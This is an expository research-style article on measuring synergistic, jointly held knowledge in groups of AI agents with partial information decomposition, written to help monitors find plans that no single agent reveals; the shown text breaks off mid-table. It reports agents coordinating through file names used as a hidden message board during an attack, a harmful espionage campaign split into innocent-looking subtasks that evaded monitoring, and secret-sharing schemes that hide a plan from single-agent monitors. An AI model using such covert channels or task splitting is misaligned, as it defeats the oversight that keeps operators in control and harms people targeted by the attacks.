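# Testing for knowledge held only jointly by a group of AI agents with partial information decomposition

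## What it means for a group to know something no member knows

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method from information theory for dividing up the information that several variables give about another variable. It separates the information that only one variable gives, the information that several variables have in common, and the information available only from several variables together, which is called synergy. Neuroscientists and climate scientists, among others, have used PID. Synergy is relevant to groups of AI agents because a plan spread across several agents might leave a trace in the synergy but none in any single agent.

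### Two agents and two bits

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin in private and record the result as a bit, 0 or 1, and each wants to know whether the two bits differ. For an agent holding a 0, the answer is "yes" if the other agent holds a 1 and "no" if the other holds a 0. Those are equally likely, so the agent can only guess. The same is true of the other agent, but anyone who sees both bits knows the answer. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or, or XOR.

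| Agent 1's bit | Agent 2's bit | Do they differ? | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | no | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1/4 |

Two quantities from information theory put numbers on this. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1 / p(y))

The answer Y is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, which gives an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Mutual information measures how far knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

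I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Each combination of agent 1's bit and the answer occurs a quarter of the time, just as it would if they were independent (½ × ½), so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and agent 1's bit carries 0 bits about the answer. The same is true of agent 2's bit. The two bits can also be treated as a single variable. The pair (0, 1) occurs a quarter of the time, always with the answer "yes", whereas under independence that combination would occur an eighth of the time (¼ × ½). The fraction is therefore 2 and its logarithm is 1. The other three pairs give the same result, so the two bits together carry 1 bit about the answer, which is enough to determine it.

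In PID, the agents' bits are the sources and the answer is the target. With real AI agents, a source is something recorded from one agent, perhaps its messages or its activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text). The target might be a plan or what the group ends up doing.

### The four parts and the missing equation

Mutual information by itself gives only the three totals: 0, 0 and 1. The idea of breaking such totals into parts comes from Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. Earlier researchers had a single number for three-way relationships, called interaction information, which had the awkward habit of going negative. Williams and Beer traced the negative values to a mixing of two opposite things, overlap between the sources and cooperation between them, and proposed to count the two separately. For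 two sources their scheme has four parts, or atoms:

- Redundant information (R) can be had from either source.
- Unique information is what one source has and the other lacks. There is one such atom for each source, U₁ and U₂.
- Synergy (S) is available only from the two sources taken together.

*Quantifying Synergistic Information* (Griffith, 2014) gives simple examples of redundant, unique and synergistic information. If both agents hold a copy of the same random bit and the target is that bit, they have 1 bit of redundant information. If each agent holds its own independent random bit and the target is the ordered pair of both, each has 1 bit of unique information. XOR is the standard example of synergy. The second example also shows that two agents can have the same amount of information about the target without any overlap in what they know.

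Three equations tie the four atoms to quantities that can be calculated:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

There are only three equations for the four unknowns, as *Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement* (2018) points out, so in most cases they don't determine the atoms. XOR is an exception because each agent alone has 0 bits and no atom may be negative. R, U₁ and U₂ must therefore all be zero, and the whole bit must be synergy.

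In an example adapted from Williams and Beer, a package is in room A, B or C with equal probability. Agent 1 learns only whether it is in C, and agent 2 learns only whether it is in B. Each agent alone then has about 0.92 bits of information about the package's location, and together they have log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The separate amounts sum to about 1.84 bits, 0.25 more than the joint total (before rounding), so redundancy must exceed synergy by 0.25 bits. The equations allow any redundancy from 0.25 to 0.92 bits, with synergy correspondingly from 0 to 0.67. To determine the amounts, Williams and Beer define redundancy as the least information that any source provides about each outcome, averaged over outcomes. This gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit unique to each agent and a third of a bit of synergy. The synergy makes intuitive sense, since the agents can establish that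 the package is in A only by combining "not in C" with "not in B".

But that answer depends on the definition. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review of the field, notes that classical information theory does not contain the extra definition needed, and that most of the work has gone into proposing redundancy functions with enough desirable properties. The proposals do not all agree. Even in Griffith's example of two separate bits, the equations require only that redundancy equal synergy, so both could be zero or both could be a full bit.

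Two further features matter when the sources are agents. First, the atoms depend on which variable is the target. In the package example, the two reports carry some synergy about the location, by Williams and Beer's measure. If the target is instead agent 1's report, and the sources are the location and agent 2's report, there is no synergy, because the location alone determines agent 1's report. Second, the number of atoms grows quickly with the number of sources. Three sources give 18, including hybrids such as information that agent 1 has alone and that agents 2 and 3 have only jointly. Griffith counts this hybrid as redundancy, which seems right here because information that one member has is not held only by the group.

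### Distributed knowledge and common knowledge

Logicians and computer scientists had an account of group knowledge well before PID, in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with who knows what. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) orders the states a group can be in with respect to a fact, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is distributed knowledge, which means that someone who knew everything each member knows would know the fact. In the next three states, some member knows the fact, then every member knows it, then every member knows that every member knows it. The strongest is common knowledge, in which every member knows the fact, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end.

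The standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, illustrates distributed knowledge, the weakest form of group knowledge, in its opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*. Alice has narrowed the object of Bob's affections down to two women, Carol and Susan, while Charlie can rule out Carol. Neither knows whom Bob loves, but together they have distributed knowledge that it is Susan. The chapter uses traffic lights to illustrate common knowledge, the strongest form. To be safe, a driver needs to know that red means stop, that other drivers know it too, and that they know that others know it. Agreements and simultaneous joint action require common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses prove that agents cannot reach it when messages between them may fail to arrive. "The group knows" could mean either form, but the question here is about distributed knowledge.

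An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation the agent cannot rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every situation that no member can rule out. In the two-coin example, if both coins came up 0, agent 1 cannot tell (0, 0) from (0, 1), and agent 2 cannot tell (0, 0) from (1, 0). The only situation neither can rule out is (0, 0), so the group has distributed knowledge that the bits match, while each agent alone would put the chance of a match at 50%.

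A group can have distributed knowledge without its members ever pooling what they know. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call it hypothetical knowledge because it requires only that the members could combine what they know. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, argue that the usual gloss, "what the members would learn if they talked", is wrong. Their counterexample is the sentence "p is true and agent 1 does not know it". Two agents can have distributed knowledge of that sentence, but as soon as they talk, agent 1 learns p and the sentence becomes false. They suggest thinking instead of an outsider with access to what every member knows. Someone running a PID test is much like that outsider, because they have records from all the agents and look for what the records show jointly.

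Galimullin and Kuijer compare twelve versions of the definition, and one difference between them matters for AI agents. The version most logicians use allows members to share what they have by any means, such as merging their databases or neural networks. A rival version allows them to contribute only what they can express in sentences of the logic. An agent may well carry something in its activations that it never writes in a message, and whether that counts towards the group's knowledge depends on which version is used.

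Halpern and Moses also describe a case in which the levels of group knowledge coincide. If processors share one memory and everything they know comes from it, then whatever any of them knows is common knowledge, and the group knows nothing beyond what each member knows. AI agents that all read the same complete transcript come close to this. A group can know something its members don't only if the members have different information.

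Distributed knowledge is much broader than synergy. It includes anything that follows from the group's pooled facts, even facts that one member already knows. It also includes conjunctions. In Griffith's example of two separate bits, neither agent knows the ordered pair, but the group has distributed knowledge of it. On the natural reading there is no synergy, because each agent fully knows one of the bits. A plan divided into steps, with each agent knowing its own step, has the same form. A plan is purely synergistic only if it is built like the XOR example, where each piece reveals nothing about the plan until someone combines them. A test for synergy could therefore miss a plan that no agent knows as a whole.

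In another respect, synergy is looser than knowledge in this logic, which is all or nothing and limited to true things. Suppose someone reverses the answer in the two-coin example one time in ten. The two coins together still provide about 0.53 bits of information about the answer, all of it synergy, but a person who saw both would be wrong one time in ten and so would not know the answer.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

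Developers increasingly run AI agents in groups, but most safety testing has looked at one system at a time. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". One of their examples is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but together they shift users' political views. Another is a chain of narrow tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising them, which together form a system for designing dangerous compounds. If a dangerous property belongs to the combination, testing each agent separately can miss it.

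Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that this part of the report was speculative. It covers the one risk factor for which they offered no case study, and they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They did have evidence for something simpler, from an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024). A capable but cautious model and a weaker but compliant one each succeeded less than 3% of the time when asked to produce vulnerable code. When the subtasks were divided between them, they succeeded 43% of the time.

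*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes three real incidents. In one, a hacking group had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and hand them to other Claude instances, and Anthropic's monitoring did not catch it. In another, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation and coordinated by using file names in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board. Anderson argues that safety often does not carry over from members to groups, and adds that, as of August 2026, the documents developers published with new models contained very few multi-agent tests.

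These incidents are a good reason to examine groups, but they are much weaker evidence that groups hold knowledge no member has. In the espionage campaign, the subagents may not have seen the whole plan, but the hackers did, and the instance that divided up the work presumably did too. The OpenAI agents wrote to each other, called themselves a "swarm" and reasoned explicitly about what their peers were doing, and someone could have read all of this in a single agent's reasoning. In PID terms, that looks more like redundancy than synergy. For now, a clear case of a group holding a plan that no member holds has to come from the laboratory.

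### Information, knowledge and plans

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes synergy as the criterion for whether the collective behaviour of AI systems is emergent, so behaviour without synergy does not count. This is precise as a necessary condition, but synergy does not show that a group knows or intends something, because it is a statistical relation that arises very easily. For example, two fair coins tossed independently in different cities carry a full bit of synergy about whether they match.

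Knowledge in the logicians' sense also requires little of an agent. Fagin and colleagues treat it as something an observer ascribes from outside, so the agent does not have to compute what it knows or be able to answer questions about it. They ascribe knowledge even to wires. In the possible-worlds model, an agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real system does. By this standard, an AI agent with both coin results somewhere in a long context knows whether they match, even if it never compares them and would answer incorrectly if asked.

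A plan requires more than jointly held information, because it has to guide what someone does. Halpern and Moses stress that an agent can act only on its local information, so a fact split between two agents cannot guide either of them until one tells the other or a third party collects both pieces. The one exception is when the environment combines the agents' actions. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in different positions. Two agents who each set one switch without seeing the other jointly determine whether the light is on, but neither knows whether it is. If they set the switches at random, there is one bit of synergy but no plan. If someone chose the settings beforehand so that the light would come on, the agents carry out a plan without knowing what it is. On a single evening, the switches can look the same in both cases. Over many evenings,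 the random light is on about half the time, while the planned one is always on. Because the planned light's state never varies, it has zero entropy, which leaves no information to decompose and therefore no synergy to detect.

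## Deciding what counts as the plan and what to record from each agent

If the plan never varies, PID has no information about it to decompose, so a tester needs records from many runs in which the plan varied. The tester also has to define the plan before measuring anything, because the PID atoms depend on the target variable. Two testers with the same records but different targets can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

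### Four small plans

Suppose two agents have to deliver a parcel to either the north or the south gate, and over many runs each gate is the destination half the time. In the simplest case, someone tells both agents which gate it is. Each agent then has 1 bit of information about the gate, and together they still have only 1 bit.

Now suppose the delivery also takes place either in the morning or at night, independently of the gate. One agent knows only the gate and the other only the time. This is a split plan, and its target is the pair (X₁, X₂) of gate and time. Each agent has 1 bit of information about the target, and together they have 2 bits.

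In a parity plan, each of two agents holds a random bit. The parcel goes to the north gate if the bits match and to the south gate if they differ. This is the exclusive-or example again, so each agent alone has 0 bits of information about the gate, and the two together have 1 bit.

A parity plan can also involve three agents, with the parcel going north if an even number of them hold a 1. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both hold a 0. The parcel then goes north if agent 3 holds a 0 and south if agent 3 holds a 1. Both are equally likely, so agents 1 and 2 learn nothing about the gate by pooling their bits. The same is true for any other values and any other pair, so every pair has 0 bits of information about the gate, while all three agents together have 1 bit.

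| Plan | Each agent | Each pair | All agents | All minus the sum of the agents | All minus the best-informed agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents know it | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Split between two agents | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-agent parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-agent parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For two agents, the information they hold jointly about the plan minus the sum of what each holds alone equals synergy minus redundancy. This difference is zero for the split plan, so synergy and redundancy are equal and both can be zero. Most people would call the split plan a distributed plan, so a distributed plan need not contain any synergy. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, treats independent pieces like these as separate secrets, each belonging to one agent, which means the agents have no redundancy and therefore no synergy. Some definitions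 of PID instead give nonzero values for both.

To test only whether the group knows more than any one member, a tester could use the last column instead. It doesn't require PID, and it identifies all three plans that no single agent knows. But it can't distinguish a split plan from a parity plan. That difference matters to a monitor, because reading one agent's records reveals half of a split plan but nothing about a parity plan.

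Real plans are likely to be mixtures. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example that is easy to restate with agents. A plan has three independent one-bit steps, A, B and C. Agent 1 knows A and B, and holds C in encrypted form. Agent 2 knows B and holds the key, a random bit that reverses the encryption. Agent 1 has 2 bits about the plan, agent 2 has 1, and together they have 3. The total equals the sum of the parts, as in the split plan, but here one bit of redundancy (step B) cancels out one bit of synergy (step C). This equality therefore doesn't prove that synergy is absent.

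### One plan, several targets

If a guard in the split plan stands at the north gate in the morning and the south gate at night, a security monitor might care less about the gate or the time than about whether the delivery will meet the guard. The agent who knows the gate can only guess, because the guard is at that gate half the time. The agent who knows the time also has to guess, but together they can work out the answer. The agents know exactly what they knew before, but their information about this new target is pure synergy.

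| Target | Agent who knows the gate | Agent who knows the time | Both | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The gate and the time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, if the steps count as separate |
| The gate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it the north gate at night? | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Will the delivery meet the guard? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third row falls in between. An agent who knows that the gate is south can rule out "the north gate at night", and so can an agent who knows that the time is morning. When both facts are true, the two agents reach the same conclusion independently. By the measure in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), the 0.31 bits that each agent has are entirely redundant, which leaves half a bit of synergy.

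A plan with four possible values allows seven yes-or-no questions, if a question and its opposite count as one. One is about the gate alone and another is about the time alone, and neither involves synergy. Four each single out one combination of gate and time, as in the third row, and the last is the guard question. So five of the seven show some synergy, although the plan as a whole need not have any.

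Unlike synergy, mutual information can never increase when a target is replaced with a less detailed one. In the table, the joint total falls from 2 bits to 1 between the first row and the last, while synergy rises from 0 to 1. *On extractable shared information* (2017) addresses this behaviour by defining an "extractable" version of any information measure as the largest value that any transformation of the target can produce. For the split plan, extractable synergy would be a full bit, because the guard question is one of the possible transformations. But it would also be a full bit for any two unrelated coins, so a tester who tries many targets and reports the highest synergy will find some almost anywhere. It is safer to fix the target in advance and choose it for a reason unrelated to the score, such as the harm that would follow from the answer.

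### Secret sharing and the limits of testing pairs

Cryptographers build parity plans on purpose. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. This would take 462 ordinary locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's threshold scheme instead divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 leave every possible value equally likely.

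With a threshold of two, the scheme needs only a straight line. In this example, the secret is 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. A dealer who knows the secret picks a random slope, say 5, and draws a line that has the value 3 at position 0. Agent 1 gets the value at position 1, which is 3 + 5 = 8, or 1 modulo 7. Agents 2 and 3 get the values at positions 2 and 3, which are 6 and 4.

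Agent 1 knows one point on the line, and exactly one line passes through that point for each of the seven possible secrets. If all seven secrets are equally likely at the start, these lines are equally likely too, so agent 1 has learned nothing about the secret. With agent 2's share as well, the slope must be 6 − 1 = 5, and going back one step from 1 gives the secret, −4, which is 3 modulo 7. Each agent alone has 0 bits of information about the secret, and any two together have log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. For a higher threshold k, Shamir replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

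The two parity plans above meet Shamir's definition with thresholds of two out of two and three out of three. In PID terms, the threshold is the order of synergy. Rauh shows that each possible rule about which combinations of participants can recover a secret corresponds to exactly one atom. If the scheme is perfect, meaning that no other combination learns anything, Williams and Beer's axioms put all the information in that atom.

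One of Rauh's examples differs from three-agent parity in what two agents can learn together. Let S be a secret bit and let Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ be random bits. Agent 1 holds Y₁ and Y₂ ⊕ S, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. Agent 2 holds Y₂ and Y₃ ⊕ S, and agent 3 holds Y₃ and Y₁ ⊕ S. No agent alone learns anything about S, but any two can recover it, since one of them always holds the random bit that hides S in the other's share. In both examples, each agent alone has 0 bits of information about the secret and the trio has 1, but a test on pairs detects the full bit here and none of it in three-agent parity.

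This matters in practice because pairs are the easiest groups to test. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured synergy between pairs in groups of ten agents and acknowledged that the test can detect only synergy of order two. For a threshold of five, a tester would have to examine all 252 groups of five among the ten agents. Riedl added a test on triplets, which subtracts the information in the best pair from the information in all three agents. This test would give 1 bit for three-agent parity, but also for a plan split into three independent steps, where the trio has 3 bits and the best pair has 2. A positive score therefore shows that no pair has all the information the trio has, but it doesn't show whether there is any synergy.

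Secret sharing also shows how much it takes to arrange a meaningful parity plan, since the dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the secret from the start. Likewise, whoever chose a parity plan held by a group of agents knew that plan, though they may not belong to the group. A parity that nobody chose is no more a plan than the state of a staircase light whose switches were set at random.

### Targets for a monitor who does not know the plan

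In a laboratory, the experimenter can be the dealer and so know the plan. A monitor watching real agents doesn't know what plan to look for, or whether there is one, and has to choose a substitute for it.

A monitor that uses the task outcome as its target will miss plans that the agents have not yet carried out, plans that fail for unrelated reasons, and plans whose effects lie outside what it counts as the outcome. It will also miss a plan that always succeeds, because the outcome never varies. Using the outcome can also overstate synergy. If the target is whether a parcel got past the guard, a plan split between the agents shows up as pure synergy.

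Another option is to measure how well the agents' current states predict their next ones, which avoids having to guess what the plan is about. In Riedl's pair test, the sources are two agents' current actions and the target is the pair of actions they take next. But suppose two unconnected agents each pick an action at random and then repeat it. The target is then a pair of independent bits, one known to each agent, which is exactly the form of the split plan. Under definitions that assign synergy to the split plan, these unconnected agents will show synergy too. Riedl also looked only one step ahead in the main analysis. This suited a game in which groups tend to overshoot and then correct, but it could miss a plan in which agents wait ten rounds before acting.

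A monitor can instead condense the group into one number. In Riedl's game the agents each guessed a number and tried to make the total match a hidden target, so the natural summary V was the group's error. The test compares how well the summary predicts its own next value with how well the individual agents' actions predict it:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive score can reflect synergy of any order, which avoids the problem with pairs. The score's weakness is that it subtracts shared information once for each agent that holds it. In one of Griffith's examples, three agents all know the same two bits of a target, and the third bit is the parity of bits they hold separately. Each agent alone has 2 bits of information about the target and the trio has 3, so the score is 3 − 6 = −3, even though one bit is available only from all three together.

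A summary also discards information. If 0 stands for the north gate and the morning, and 1 for the south gate and the night, then "north at night" and "south in the morning" both sum to 1, so a monitor who records only the sum cannot tell those plans apart. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* notes that researchers can now train a program to find the summary with the highest score. This removes the guesswork, but it is also a search over targets and carries the risk of such a search.

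The last option is to plant the target, so that the tester knows what the measure ought to find. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026) does this with a staffing problem. The facts needed to solve it are spread among the agents, and nobody tells them the answer. Each fact contains a distinctive number, so the experimenters can see in the messages which facts an agent has disclosed. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) generate their cases from known probability distributions, so they can calculate the exact answer a perfect reasoner would give with all the evidence. Planted targets don't cover plans the agents come up with themselves, and Chu and Shen leave open how far results from such artificial tasks carry over to others.

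### What to record from each agent

The tester also has to choose the sources. An agent's private context is everything it has been given to read, including its instructions and any messages it has received. Its activations are what the network computes from that context, and its messages and actions are what comes out. These form a chain, and a basic theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to chains. If a variable Z depends on the target Y only through X, then

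I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

An agent's messages can't contain more information about a planted plan than its context does, and all the agents' messages together can't contain more than all their contexts together.

Recording only the probabilities that agents report can lose everything they jointly know about the outcome. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If each reports only how likely the order is to be correct, each says 50% whatever it has seen. The agents' contexts together hold 1 bit about whether the order is correct, but their reports hold none. Chu and Shen give a general formula for this loss, I(Y; U | S, P), where Y is the outcome, U is the agents' private evidence, S is what they all know and P is the set of exact probabilities they report. It measures how much U would still add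 about Y for someone who already had S and P.

They then tested the formula on language models. In a task about matching orders to products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the underlying specifications got all 60. In another task, each agent saw a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a parity code. Across nine versions of this task, the loss with the larger of two Qwen models stayed within about 0.03 bits of the formula's prediction. But probability reports were enough to recover the exact joint answer when three agents had sensor readings that were independent of one another once the machine's state was fixed.

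Recording only the agents' actions can hide even more. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents, Alice and Bob, who hold alternate bits of a sequence. The chance that action 1 is correct starts at one half. The first bit moves it up or down by 0.20, the parity of the first two bits by 0.15, and the parity of all three by 0.10. If the agents tell each other only which action they prefer, every message repeats Alice's first bit, however long they talk. In a log of those actions, the agents would appear to have identical information, even though pooling all three bits would reverse the decision in a quarter of cases.

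Recording less from each agent can create synergy where there was none, because the data-processing inequality limits the totals but not the individual atoms. Suppose both agents in a two-agent parity plan know both bits, and so know the gate. Agent 1 happens to mention only the first bit, and agent 2 only the second. A tester who records the messages gets 0 bits about the gate from each agent alone and 1 bit from the two together, the same pattern as a parity plan that neither agent knows. Recording the agents' contexts would give 1 bit in all three cases. Synergy between messages is therefore weak evidence that no member knows the plan.

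The inequality suggests a cautious way to combine the records. If an agent's context has no information about the plan, nothing the agent computes from that context can have any either, so the context is the right record for showing that a member does not know the plan. Any record can show that the group has the information, because any information the messages hold jointly must have been in the contexts. A tester can therefore subtract the information in the best-informed agent's context from the joint information in the messages. If the result is positive, the group has more information about the plan than any single member.

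Targets that lie in the future are an exception. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a random choice can influence what happens next. If an agent picks a gate by chance and the others follow, its message predicts the outcome better than its earlier context did. Recording the context with the message included solves this problem.

Contexts have the opposite fault because they include information the agent may be unable to use. Chu and Shen gave a model a compressed table with 1,024 entries and asked for one of them. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens and all 25 with a limit eight times as large, though its context contained the same information both times. Activations are closer to what the model has worked out, but they consist of thousands of numbers at each step, which makes synergy much harder to estimate.

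### Communication and orchestrators

Messages between agents change how information about the plan is distributed. In the two-agent parity plan, each agent starts with 0 bits about the gate, but together they have 1 bit, which is synergistic. If agent 1 sends its bit to agent 2, agent 2 has the full 1 bit on its own, and the information becomes unique to agent 2. Once agent 2 replies with the gate, each agent has the same 1 bit, and the information is redundant. The group's total stays at 1 bit throughout. A tester who records only what each agent knew at the start will keep reporting synergy even after both agents know the plan, so an agent's context should include every message it has received by the time of the test.

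But messages do not always pool everything. In Shi and colleagues' task, the agents pool what they know if they share exact probabilities, but not if they share only preferred actions. Each probability encodes all the parities so far and the next speaker can add one more, so the last speaker ends up with everything relevant that the two of them hold. Real models pool information less reliably. One of Chu and Shen's tasks pairs an agent that knows an error code with an agent that holds the manual. A small Gemma model left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, so the agent with the manual didn't know what to look up. A tester therefore has to check what the agents sent and received rather than assume that a conversation has removed the synergy.

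If an orchestrating agent holds the whole plan, the group no longer holds it only jointly. Griffith shows this by adding a third source that already has the answer to the exclusive-or example. The original two sources still determine the answer together, and neither gives any information about it alone, but the group as a whole has no synergy. Shamir describes a deliberate version, in which any three executives can together sign a company's cheques, but the president holds three shares and can sign alone. If the tester leaves the orchestrator out of the sources, the test will find synergy again, but that result will be true only of the other agents, not of the whole group.

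Many current systems have such an agent. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent, the lead, had instructions to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999. The agents kept plans in a shared repository, and tasks and notes in a shared database. Anyone looking for the overall plan could have started with the lead's context or the repository.

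Removing the orchestrator doesn't guarantee that the agents hold the plan only jointly. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler with no orchestrator and no direct messages. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file in the shared repository, and usually chose what seemed the most obvious next problem. But every agent worked towards the same stated goal and could read the same progress notes, which is close to the shared memory that Halpern and Moses discuss. Only work that an agent had not yet uploaded stayed private.

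Practical pressure seems to push in the same direction. According to Martin, an earlier attempt at the Fermat proof went badly because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and a platform that showed all of them the remaining pieces fixed this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, and that they struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. For now, the teams that work best are probably the least likely to have a plan that no single member knows.

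A lead with 999 helpers still can't follow everything they do. It may know who is working on which statement without knowing how two unfinished proofs will fit together, and a fact that depends on both could be synergistic even when the lead is one of the sources. To find it, a tester would have to make that fact the target instead of the division of work, which the lead already knows.

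## Choosing a measure of synergy

Apart from sampling error, there is no dispute about how much each of two agents knows about a plan, or how much they know together. Their synergy also depends on how the tester defines redundancy, and the common definitions disagree even about the split plan. The three amounts of information still limit the synergy that any definition can give, so it helps to work out those limits first.

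### The range for synergy

Let I₁ and I₂ be the information each agent has about the plan alone, and I₁₂ the information they have together. The unique parts are U₁ = I₁ − R and U₂ = I₂ − R. Putting these into I₁₂ = R + U₁ + U₂ + S and solving for synergy gives

S = I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂ + R

If a tester switches to a definition that gives one more bit of redundancy, synergy also rises by one bit. This happens because redundant information is part of both I₁ and I₂, so adding them counts it twice. When more of the agents' information overlaps, less of the joint total is available from one agent or the other alone, so more of it must come from combining them.

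If no atom may be negative, redundancy lies between zero and the smaller of I₁ and I₂. Any more than that would make the less-informed agent's unique information negative. Synergy can't be negative either, so

max(0, I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂) ≤ S ≤ I₁₂ − max(I₁, I₂)

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves the matching limits on redundancy. The upper limit for synergy is how much more the two agents know together than the better-informed agent knows alone.

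For the two-agent parity plan, I₁ and I₂ are both zero, so both limits are 1 bit and every definition with non-negative atoms gives 1 bit of synergy. For the split plan, synergy can range from 0 to 1 bit. The range is never wider than the information the less-informed agent has alone, so the choice of definition matters only when each agent alone has some information about the plan.

### I_min, MMI and BROJA

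I_min is the definition that Williams and Beer used for the package example. They wanted to allow for two agents that have the same amount of information on average but are informative about different outcomes. They therefore took one outcome y at a time and measured how much an agent's record reduces the surprise of that outcome:

I(Y = y; X) = Σₓ p(x | y) [ log₂ (1 / p(y)) − log₂ (1 / p(y | x)) ]

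Redundancy is the smaller of the two agents' values for each outcome, averaged over the outcomes:

I_min = Σ_y p(y) min { I(Y = y; X₁), I(Y = y; X₂) }

In the split plan, each of the four combinations of gate and time has a surprise of 2 bits. Knowing either the gate or the time leaves two combinations and cuts the surprise to 1 bit. Each agent therefore has 1 bit about every combination, so the minimum is always 1, and I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. I_min finds redundancy even though the agents know completely different things, because it compares only how much they know about each outcome. Critics of this result proposed that two independent sources should have zero redundancy when the target is just the pair of them, a rule now called the independent identity property.

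MMI, for minimum mutual information, is simpler:

R = min(I₁, I₂), and so S = I₁₂ − max(I₁, I₂)

MMI also gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the split plan. Its main justification comes from *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014), which studied variables that jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to several variables). It shows that when the target is a single Gaussian variable, a definition reduces to MMI if its redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the target.

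Most plans are not a single Gaussian variable. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* accepts that MMI may not suit other kinds of data, but notes that it still gives an upper bound on redundancy. Because synergy rises with redundancy, MMI also gives an upper bound on synergy, which makes it the least conservative choice. MMI assigns the less-informed agent zero unique information, whatever that agent knows.

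BROJA, named after its five authors' initials, comes from *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013). It starts from the idea that unique information should be useful for something. Suppose someone pays an agent according to how well its action suits the plan. Agent 1 has unique information if it can expect to earn more than agent 2 in at least one such task. In the split plan, one agent does better at naming the gate and the other at naming the time, so both have unique information. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as requiring that someone with unique information be able to prove they have it.

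What an agent can expect to earn depends on how its own record relates to the plan, and not on how the two agents' records relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore assume that the same is true of unique information. They consider every probability distribution Q in which each agent, taken separately, relates to the plan exactly as it does in reality. The relation between the two agents' records can otherwise vary freely. Then

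U₁ = min over Q of I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂)

S = I₁₂ − min over Q of I_Q(X₁, X₂; Y)

The second formula finds the arrangement in which pooling the records helps least, then measures synergy as how much more pooling helps with the real agents. *Properties of Unique Information* (2019) interprets this arrangement as a way of combining the two sources with no synergy about the target.

In the split plan, one agent's record is always the gate and the other's is always the time. The plan determines both records, so only the real distribution qualifies. The minimum is then the full 2 bits, so under BROJA each agent has one unique bit and there is no synergy. In the two-agent parity plan, neither agent's bit alone is related to the gate, so Q can be three independent coin tosses. The minimum is then 0, and the whole bit is synergy.

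The table compares the three definitions on these plans and on four other cases. One is the three-step plan in which one agent holds a step in encrypted form and the other holds the key. In the last, two agents each receive a report of the gate, and each report is right 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| Case | Each agent | Together | Range for synergy | BROJA | I_min | MMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
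| Split plan | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
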